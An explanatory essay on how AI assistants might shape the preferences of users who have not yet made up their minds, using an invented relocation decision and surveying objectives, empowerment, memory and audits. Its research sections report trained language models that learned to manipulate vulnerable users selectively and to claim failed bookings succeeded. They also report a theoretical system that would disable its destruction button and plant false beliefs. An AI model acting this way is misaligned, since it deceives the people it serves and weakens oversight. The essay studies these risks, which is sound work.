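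A developer could avoid rewarding end-of-conversation approval by using the initial objective, which means learning what a user wants first and then optimising for that. Carroll and colleagues mention generative elicitation, in which a language model writes its own questions, as a way to model what the user wants. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking while it is learning his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those ways of thinking, even if he was about to question them himself. Had Bob already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would have pulled him back to those beliefs each time he drifted away. Learning his preferences again every month might not change this, since he would keep asking to stay as he is.

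### How far ahead the system looks

A theorem in the paper partly supports the view that long horizons are what reward changing the person. Suppose a person starts in one evaluating state, some action would move her permanently into another, and chance plays no part. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy under the real-time objective changes her when the horizon is long enough.

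The reason is that influencing a person lowers the assistant's score once but raises it repeatedly afterward. Suppose that unsettling Mara loses the assistant 30 points of her approval, and that the new Mara would score each week 3 points higher. Over *H* weeks, changing her raises the total score when 3*H* > 30, so an assistant that plans for eight weeks leaves her alone and one that plans for a year changes her. The theorem doesn't address whether the change is bad, and would apply equally if the assistant were teaching her to enjoy jazz. It also describes optimal policies, which real training may not find.

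Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps or yields reward slowly, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so only an objective that counts later effects discourages it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

A developer may also lengthen the horizon without noticing. Suppose an assistant chooses each reply by predicting whether the user will still be a subscriber next month, and the developer keeps retraining the predictor on the results. Although the assistant considers only one reply at a time, Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this loop amounts to a standard method for finding the best long-term policy, if the predictions are accurate enough and users in general behave much as before.

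### What each objective would do with Mara

Unlike Bob and Derek, who start with a view, Mara has no ranking of moving against staying, but the formulas still require a number for each. In the invented scores used earlier, she would rate moving 8 and staying 5 after five years in the new city, and moving 5 and staying 8 after five years at home.

The real-time and final objectives barely distinguish between the two lives, because Mara would end up rating either one 8, so a trivial difference decides the choice. If people who move tend to score slightly more generously, say 8.2, these objectives reward the assistant for talking every undecided user into moving.

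**Initial.** The assistant needs scores from a woman who has none, so it will use whatever scores its first interview produced. If that interview opened with the salary and moving came out ahead, 6.1 to 6, the assistant would promote the move all week and treat her later doubts as an obstacle.

The **natural-shift** objective weights each of Mara's possible future selves by how likely she was to become that person without the assistant. If *p* is the probability that she would have come to favour moving, then moving scores 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 3*p*, and staying scores 8 − 3*p*. Moving scores higher when *p* is above a half. In the earlier example, *p* was 30% if she rang her sister and 70% if she spent the evening on a property website. The assistant should therefore recommend staying in the first case, by 7.1 to 5.9, and moving in the second, by the same margin.

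Under the constrained objective, the assistant must not change her chances of favouring either city at all. It could correct the spelling in her letter to the firm, but almost any conversation about the decision might break this rule.

**Myopic.** It should say whatever she would most like to hear next, which at eleven at night may be a firm verdict.

**Privileged.** The designer picks the standpoint. Extrapolated volition is an objective of this kind, with an idealised Mara as the judge.

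**Unambiguously desirable.** Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the rule allows an AI system to persuade Taylor either way. This is a rare case where the rule permits help with an unformed preference, but it doesn't specify which career to encourage. A system that earned a commission from cookery schools could therefore steer Taylor towards cooking.

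Mara's case differs because if she does nothing, the offer lapses and she stays. The Mara who would have settled at home rates moving 5 and staying 8, so the rule forbids persuading her to move. Persuading her to stay is no worse than inaction for any of her possible selves, so the rule allows it. If the firm had already transferred her, making the move the default, the same rule would have protected the move. Because the rule favors whatever happens by default, it offers reasonable protection against a salesman but is a poor way to help someone choose.

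### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers faced this problem before AI researchers did, because a person who takes a job or has a child is also choosing for a later self whose preferences may differ. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Parfit doubted that people could judge their lives from outside time, since they make every judgement at some point within it. He discusses a *present-aim theory*, on which it is rational to act on one's current aims and give no special weight to later ones. This resembles the initial objective, recalculated each day. On the rival *self-interest theory*, people should do what is best for them over their whole lives, even against their present aims. This theory matches none of the eight objectives neatly, because it doesn't specify which self judges what is best.

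Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should take a weighted average of how her different selves value an option. Suppose Mara gives her past self a weight of 0.2 and her present and future selves 0.4 each. Her present self is torn and scores both moving and staying 6. Her future self will score whichever option she chose 8. If she consults the past self who had just graduated and dreamed of running a team, and who would have scored moving 9 and staying 4, then moving gets 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 and staying gets 6.4. If she consults the past self who had just moved in with her partner, and who would have scored moving 4 and staying 9, the totals are reversed.

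The weights in the average make explicit a judgement that the eight objectives leave implicit in a subscript, but she still has to make that judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection that nobody knows how to set the weights applies here, and Carroll and colleagues add that weights that change over time can produce plans a person won't carry out. Mara might move for two years intending to come back, but by the end give more weight to the self who likes it there, and stay. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights can be cleanly separated from preferences, since how much Bob cares about his converted self's happiness already seems to be one of his preferences.

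L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Bob's converters would pass that test. Pettigrew has proposed a stricter one that protects Bob, in which the person must agree both before and after the nudge that it benefits her. The unambiguously desirable objective extends this idea to every self the person could become. Pettigrew's test doesn't help with Mara, because on Monday she cannot yet say whether a push towards moving would benefit her.

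### What trained models did

The theory predicts that a model will learn to influence people wherever doing so increases its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained it on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

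One of their four settings is close to Mara's situation. Users ask for advice about whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and the share of users who went ahead rose sharply. The researchers admit that the setting is unrealistic because the harmful choice always turns out well. It still shows that a model can learn to push undecided people even when its training objective doesn't explicitly reward pushing them.

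In the other settings, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though all the models tested are now old and small.

In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, and hinted in those users' background details that they were gullible or dependent. Most worryingly, the model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while advising the other 98% properly, even when the descriptions no longer said that the users were gullible. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly see good advice, and the models' scores on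 standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the test scores. Having another model screen out harmful conversations often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling, which the screening model was less likely to catch. When prompted to write out its reasoning, a trained model almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good. An assistant's sincere-sounding account of why it steered Mara would therefore be weak evidence of what training had rewarded.

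These experiments support the claim that short horizons don't prevent influence, since each conversation lasted only one or two turns. They don't test the long-horizon theorem. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They also did not measure lasting changes in preference. The model matched views that the drug users and political partisans already held. The undecided users changed what they did, which is not quite the same as changing what they want. The main limitation is that the users were language models following the researchers' instructions about what to reward.

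Evidence from real people supports the same conclusion but concerns milder behaviour. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the cause. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that might distort their judgement, so training on those ratings could also reward influence.

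### Putting a price on influence

A developer can also keep a conventional objective and subtract a penalty for changing people. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used records of past behaviour to learn how users' preferences change, then predicted how a new recommender would change them. They considered some shifts safe, such as those that would have happened anyway, and penalised the recommender for causing others. In simulations, this avoided manipulative recommendations while still producing engagement. The simulated users had preferences from the start, and the researchers assumed they knew how those preferences produced clicks.

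For Mara, a penalty might look like this:

$$\text{expected rating} - \lambda\,|p - p_0|$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that she would have come to favour moving without the assistant, *p* is the probability with it, and λ is the penalty per unit of change in that probability. Suppose a one-sided conversation would raise her expected rating by 1 point and shift the probability by 0.2. At λ = 4 the penalty is 0.8, which is less than the gain in rating, so the assistant still has the one-sided conversation. At λ = 6 the penalty is 1.2, so the assistant avoids it.

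The penalty is the same whether the person changes her mind for good or bad reasons. If the assistant knows that the firm is about to close its new office, telling her might also shift the probability by 0.2, and at λ = 6 it would keep quiet unless telling her raised her rating by more than 1.2. The developer also has to supply $p_0$, which for someone as undecided as Mara again depends on what counts as doing nothing.

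### Accepting influence and limiting it

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, starts from the view that systems like these will always influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence rather than try to eliminate it. Their model of the person has separate layers for passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and it tracks beliefs separately from these. It also distinguishes what the AI system does from how its designers arranged the interaction, such as the order of the questions, so that one can ask which caused a change in the person.

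The system then uses its best estimate of the person's well-being to try to improve it within five limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, although the designer sets them and Mara may not share them.

| Limit | Requirement | What remains to be specified |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$: conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time, stays low | How to separate the layers and measure conflict between them |
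| Reflective endorsement | $D_{\text{refl}} \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$: looking back at the end, she has little wish that things had gone differently | When to ask, and which parts of the past count as changeable |
| Bounded influence | $\sum_t \Delta(t) \leq B$ and every $\Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$: her expected preferences stay close to a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the size of both limits |
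| Epistemic integrity | On average, factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow | Which beliefs count, and who decides what is an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her ability to shape her future | Any threshold, since this limit has no inequality |

The paper reports no experiments and describes itself as a sketch whose open choices are research questions. Some of its limits would remain even with better measurement.

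Inner coherence penalises inner conflict, which an assistant could reduce by persuading Mara to care less about her work. Reflective endorsement depends on what Mara approves of at the end, so on its own it has the same weakness as the final objective, because the converted Bob would endorse everything. An assistant can satisfy epistemic integrity while mentioning only five true considerations out of twenty, because this need not make any of Mara's beliefs less accurate.

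Bounded influence is the most precise of the five, but its formula misses some of the influence it is meant to limit. The distance Δ(*t*) compares the *average* preference at time *t* under the system with the average under the baseline. Suppose Mara's preference is measured from −1 (firmly for staying) to +1 (firmly for moving), and would have remained at 0 without the assistant. Talking to the assistant moves her to −1 or +1 with equal probability, depending on how it happens to open the conversation. Both averages are 0, so Δ(*t*) is 0 even though the assistant's opening determined her preference.

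Adding up the distances also means that a lasting change uses more of the budget *B* than a brief one of the same size. A shift of 0.2 that persists for ten weeks uses 2.0, while the same shift for only the week in which she signs the contract uses 0.2. A teacher who helps her become more confident over those ten weeks would therefore use ten times as much of the budget as a salesman who unsettles her during the week she signs. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast a person changes, but it limits how far she may be from the baseline at any time, however gradually she got there.

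Kanwal and Tran are right that the baseline need not be inaction. For a tutoring system, they suggest comparing a student's development with how the student would have developed under a human tutor, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline is a bad guide when people's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. They criticise the unambiguously desirable objective because it would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues concede that it often would, though Taylor's case shows that it doesn't always. Kanwal and Tran avoid this problem by allowing some influence, but the designer must then decide how much influence is too much.

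The limit that suits Mara best is the one without an inequality. The assistant should avoid closing off either life while she has not yet formed a preference between them. This is hard when the firm wants an answer by Friday, because waiting would close off one of them.

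## Acting while the preference is still open, and checking afterwards

Mara's assistant can read her email, book trains and send replies for her. The firm wants an answer by Friday, so the assistant may have to act before she has made up her mind.

### Steps that leave the question open

The assistant can drop any option, such as the duller local job, that falls below some other option in all her plausible rankings. That leaves moving and staying, and the assistant can favour steps she could easily undo. It could ask the firm for two more weeks, book a refundable ticket for a visit, or find out how much notice her landlord needs. Giving notice on the flat would be harder to undo, because somebody else might rent it by the time she changed her mind.

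Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. If the assistant asks Mara's manager for a reference, Mara can still stay in her job, but the manager now knows she was thinking of leaving and may give the next promotion to someone else. Before each step, the assistant should consider what Mara and her partner would lose if they later undid it.

If the firm refuses to extend the deadline, the assistant should hand the choice back to Mara and tell her what she has to decide, by when, and what will happen if she doesn't reply. It should not accept for her, even if it predicts that she would probably accept.

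### What waiting is worth

Economists have a model of why people pay to keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between sets of options now and pick one option from their set later. Someone has a *preference for flexibility* if she considers a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it. She may also strictly prefer having two options to having either one alone, which would make no sense if she already knew which she would pick. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if she were unsure of her own future tastes. In the notation of Sadowski, a set *A* is worth

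$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \mu(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here *s* is a taste she might turn out to have, μ(*s*) is its probability, and $u_s(x)$ is how much she would value option *x* if she had that taste.

Suppose Mara will later value one of her two options at 10 and the other at 0, and each is equally likely to be the one she values. Committing to either option now has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If she keeps both open, she can pick the one she turns out to value, which is worth 10. Worry and lost goodwill at the firm reduce the value of waiting by 2, to 8, which is still more than 5, so she should wait.

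She should still wait if she leans one way, unless the leaning is strong. If the chance that she will come to value moving is *p*, committing to the likelier option is worth 10*p* or 10(1 − *p*), whichever is larger. Waiting is better as long as *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. But waiting helps only if she learns something. If she picks the right option at the end with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* − 2. When *p* is 0.5, committing now is worth 5, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 0.7. Two weeks in which she avoids thinking about the offer would be worse than committing now.

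The example also assumes that the assistant has no influence over which option she comes to value. If it does, the formula gives it no reason to avoid steering her. Keeping both options open is worth 10 at any value of *p*, so waiting is still worth 8 if the assistant spends the two weeks making sure that she comes to favour moving. Hurrying her can even score higher than waiting. If the assistant could talk her into wanting the move this evening, at a loss of 1, moving at once would be worth 9, more than the 8 from waiting. And if she would come to value whichever life she entered, committing now would be worth 10, so waiting would lose 2.

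A designer can remove this incentive by using the same probabilities for every plan, so that no plan scores higher by changing what Mara will want. The designer must then choose where those probabilities come from, and for an undecided person they depend on what "without the assistant" means. A simpler precaution is to use the calculation only to decide whether to wait, never what to say to her while she waits.

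Later work also suggests when following the model would not suit Mara. Ahn and Sarver describe when a person correctly anticipates her later choices, and when she completely overlooks tastes that she turns out to have. If it has never occurred to Mara that she might enjoy living alone, she will undervalue a six-month trial in the new city. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for a person who sometimes prefers a smaller set of options. Mara might find that she cannot settle back into her life at home while the offer stands, or she might ask the assistant not to show her flats after ten at night. An assistant that always kept as many options open as possible would serve her badly in both cases.

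### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers build systems that increase what a person can bring about, without inferring what she wants. They often measure this by *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has two bits of empowerment, and someone whose actions make no difference has none. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to assistance. Its agent makes it easier for the person to reach her goal herself, instead of guessing the goal and taking her there.

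Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings. In one test, a simulated person crosses a grid to reach a goal while the assistant moves obstacles. The new method and the earlier one ended up about equally good with two obstacles, but with more obstacles the new method did much better and the earlier one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, and 39 with one that tried to infer the reward.

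Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The average is over all the rewards she might have, which they assume are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about any particular wish. Mara cares about a few features of her life, and an assistant could give her control over many others without helping her. The tests also used only simulated people.

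Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried a version with real programmers. A language model that suggests code often starts well and then continues past a point where the programmer wanted something else. The researchers trained their assistant on stretches of code that another model found easy to predict. Each stretch was the longest continuation that satisfied

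$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

where π̂ is the other model's probability for the continuation and η is a threshold. The assistant should then write the routine parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

Eighteen people used this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions were capped in length, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy the trained one more. The participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. With so few people, the true share who would prefer it could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long and less frequent, so people may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less.

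For Mara, the same idea would mean an assistant that opens her reply to the firm with thanks and stops before the sentence that accepts or declines. But an important sentence can be easy to predict. If nine in ten people who write such letters accept, the model may write "I am delighted to accept" for her. It might not stop even if accepting and declining were equally likely. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 in their study with people, which by their conversion allows any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16, and each of two equally likely sentences has a probability of 1 in 2. An assistant for decisions like Mara's would therefore need a list of sentences that it must leave to her, however predictable they are.

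Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals she could attain, and they deliberately keep the system from forming beliefs about which goals she has. If $C_g$ is her probability of attaining goal *g*, reduced for delay, her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

They suggest setting ζ to 2, which gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. Suppose Mara has only two goals, living in the new city and living in the old one, and ignore the reduction for delay. Committing makes one certain and the other impossible, which gives her log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she could still attain either with a probability of 0.9, she would have log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.7 bits. Keeping both open scores higher than committing as long as each probability is above about 0.71. If the only risk is that the firm withdraws the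 offer, she can certainly stay in the old city, so waiting scores higher even if the offer has a 10% chance of surviving.

Heitzig and Potham derive several sensible behaviors from this objective. The system would not offer a person more options than she could choose among reliably. It would ask her to confirm an irreversible order, because she might have given it by mistake. In one of their examples, where she errs 10% of the time, it acts after an order and one confirmation. Other behaviors they derive are worrying. The system would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. For example, it could tell Mara that her partner had already agreed to compromise, and tell her partner the same about her. The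 paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how a real system trained this way would behave.

Having more options also doesn't always make a person's life better. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. A higher salary would let Mara bring about more things, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment might favour the move before she had said anything about it.

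Helping her could also disempower her partner. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 small grid worlds and checked whether helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment, compared with an assistant that acted at random. Assistants trained to empower the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what they were able to do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place, perhaps because they treated the bystander's movements as interference.

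Among 106 layouts where an assistant had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Unlike Mara's partner, the bystanders could not object or adapt. Still, an assistant that keeps Mara flexible by moving the couple's lease to a monthly contract makes her partner's home less secure, and it should not do that without asking them both.

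### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. Suppose that on Monday night, after a long discussion of the salary, Mara says, "I suppose I'd go." Her assistant saves "User wants to move." On Thursday, she asks for help with a message to her partner, and it drafts one explaining how they will manage the distance. If she sends it, the assistant has more evidence that she wants to move, although that evidence came from its own note.

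The error can grow even if she says nothing more about the job. In the earlier model with two hypotheses, one "career" answer gives odds of 4 to 1 that she puts her career first. If the assistant reads its saved note in two later conversations and treats it as a new answer each time, the odds rise to 64 to 1, and its confidence goes from 80% to 98.5% based on a single remark.

A better note would record what happened and leave the conclusion open.

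| | Saved as a fact | Saved as an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Wants to move | Said "I suppose I'd go" on Monday night, after discussing the salary |
| Status | None | Leaning, not decided |
| What could change it | None | Talk with her partner on Wednesday |
| When to review it | Never | Thursday morning |
| What the assistant may do | Draft an acceptance | Ask before assuming either answer |

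The status should be in words, because a percentage is ambiguous. "60% likely to want to move" could mean that Mara has decided but the assistant is unsure what she chose, or that she has not decided yet. In the first case the assistant can ask her, but in the second the question may shape her answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) recommends that systems record how confident they are about a user's preferences and act conservatively when unsure. That is sensible, but a confidence score alone would not show whether Mara has decided.

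Notes also need expiry dates that depend on their subject. A note that Mara refuses to work weekends might last a year. A note about a leaning she expressed late at night should last a few days at most, and any note about the offer should expire when the offer does. Some events, such as Wednesday's talk, should trigger an early review. When a note expires, the assistant should treat its subject as an open question again, but keep the original remark so that Mara can see how her view has changed. Nobody seems to have tested which expiry dates work best, so these periods are only guesses.

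Gârbacea also argues that people should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, override particular entries and reset the whole profile. One reason is *value lock-in*, where a system serves someone's current preferences so well that she never has reason to revise them. If the assistant shows Mara only flats and career advice for the new city, she may have little reason to reconsider. A written profile also helps with privacy, since she can delete a note about doubts she wouldn't want her partner to read on a shared computer.

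An editable profile is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people can accept a wrong description of themselves, as they did in the choice-blindness survey. If Mara opens her profile and reads "You want to move", she may agree because it sounds like something she said. The assistant should first ask for her current view, then show her its interpretation next to her own earlier words.

### What developers' guidelines say about autonomy

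Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. As Sharma and colleagues note, developers often use these documents to generate training data, so the wording can affect what a model learns.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and count selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as possible forms of steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. It accepts people relying on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if the model is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Both companies revise these documents,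 so a designer should check the current wording.

These rules would forbid most of what the relocation salesman does. They help less when the order in which an assistant raises true considerations decides the outcome, even though the assistant has no agenda and hides nothing. The assistant could comply by telling Mara that the order might matter and letting her choose it, though neither rule clearly requires that. The standard of what she would endorse on reflection has a familiar problem, since different ways of reflecting could lead her to endorse different things.

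Publishing a guideline also does not show that a model follows it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user. A developer that wants its assistant to protect people's autonomy therefore has to measure what happens to the people who use it.

### An audit after the conversation

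The tests for a settled preference help the assistant decide how to begin. An audit afterwards checks whether the view Mara reached holds up outside the conversation. The first four steps should come before she signs anything, while changing her answer can still make a difference.

The assistant should wait at least one night before asking her again, because the change in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely disappeared after one more task. It should not remind her of her earlier answer. If she has changed her mind, it should ask what happened in between.

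Mara could check her view without the AI by writing down what she intends to do and why, without looking at the transcript or saved profile. If she can give reasons only after rereading what the assistant wrote, the assistant may have supplied more of her view than she realised. She may also just be tired or bad at writing, so difficulty giving reasons doesn't prove that the view isn't hers, but it is a reason to talk again.

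**A second interviewer can help check the answer.** This could be a friend or a separate assistant that can't see the first one's notes and opens with a different subject. If both conversations lead to the same answer, the first interviewer's habits are less likely to explain it, though two copies of the same model may share a bias. A developer with many users can learn more from a randomised trial of two interviewers.

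The assistant should show her the written summary after the first three steps, because reading it could influence her answers to them. The summary should list what she said, what the assistant inferred, what is still undecided and which considerations they never discussed. To check whether she is reading critically, the assistant could leave a blank for her to fill in, such as "The main thing that would change my mind is…". The assistant should not plant a false statement to see whether she notices, because she might adopt it.

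If any of these steps produces a different answer, the assistant should mark the question as open again and pause any work based on the old answer. It should not average the answers or keep asking until they agree.

Some months later, the assistant can record Mara's regret by asking separately whether she wishes she had chosen differently and whether she wishes the conversation had gone differently. She may regret moving if the new office closes unexpectedly, yet have no complaint about the advice. Or she may be happy in the new city but still resent that nobody mentioned her partner's job. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring regret against a change that was readily available at the time, which stops people from blaming the assistant for failing to foresee everything.

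Low regret is only weak evidence of a good process, as in the trials of decision aids. The people who regret a decision most may have stopped using the assistant. Suppose a developer contacts 100 former users, 60 reply, and 6 of those have regrets. The regret rate is 10% among those who replied, but could be anywhere from 6% to 46% among all 100. The developer should report how many people did not reply, and compare regret between people who had different interviewers.

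Satisfaction ratings cannot replace any of these steps. Users usually give them before they have experienced the consequences of their decision, and they have tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations higher. Gârbacea adds that satisfied users have nothing to compare the service with. In the invented trial where the choice of interviewer changed what many people decided, everyone could still have rated their interviewer nine out of ten.
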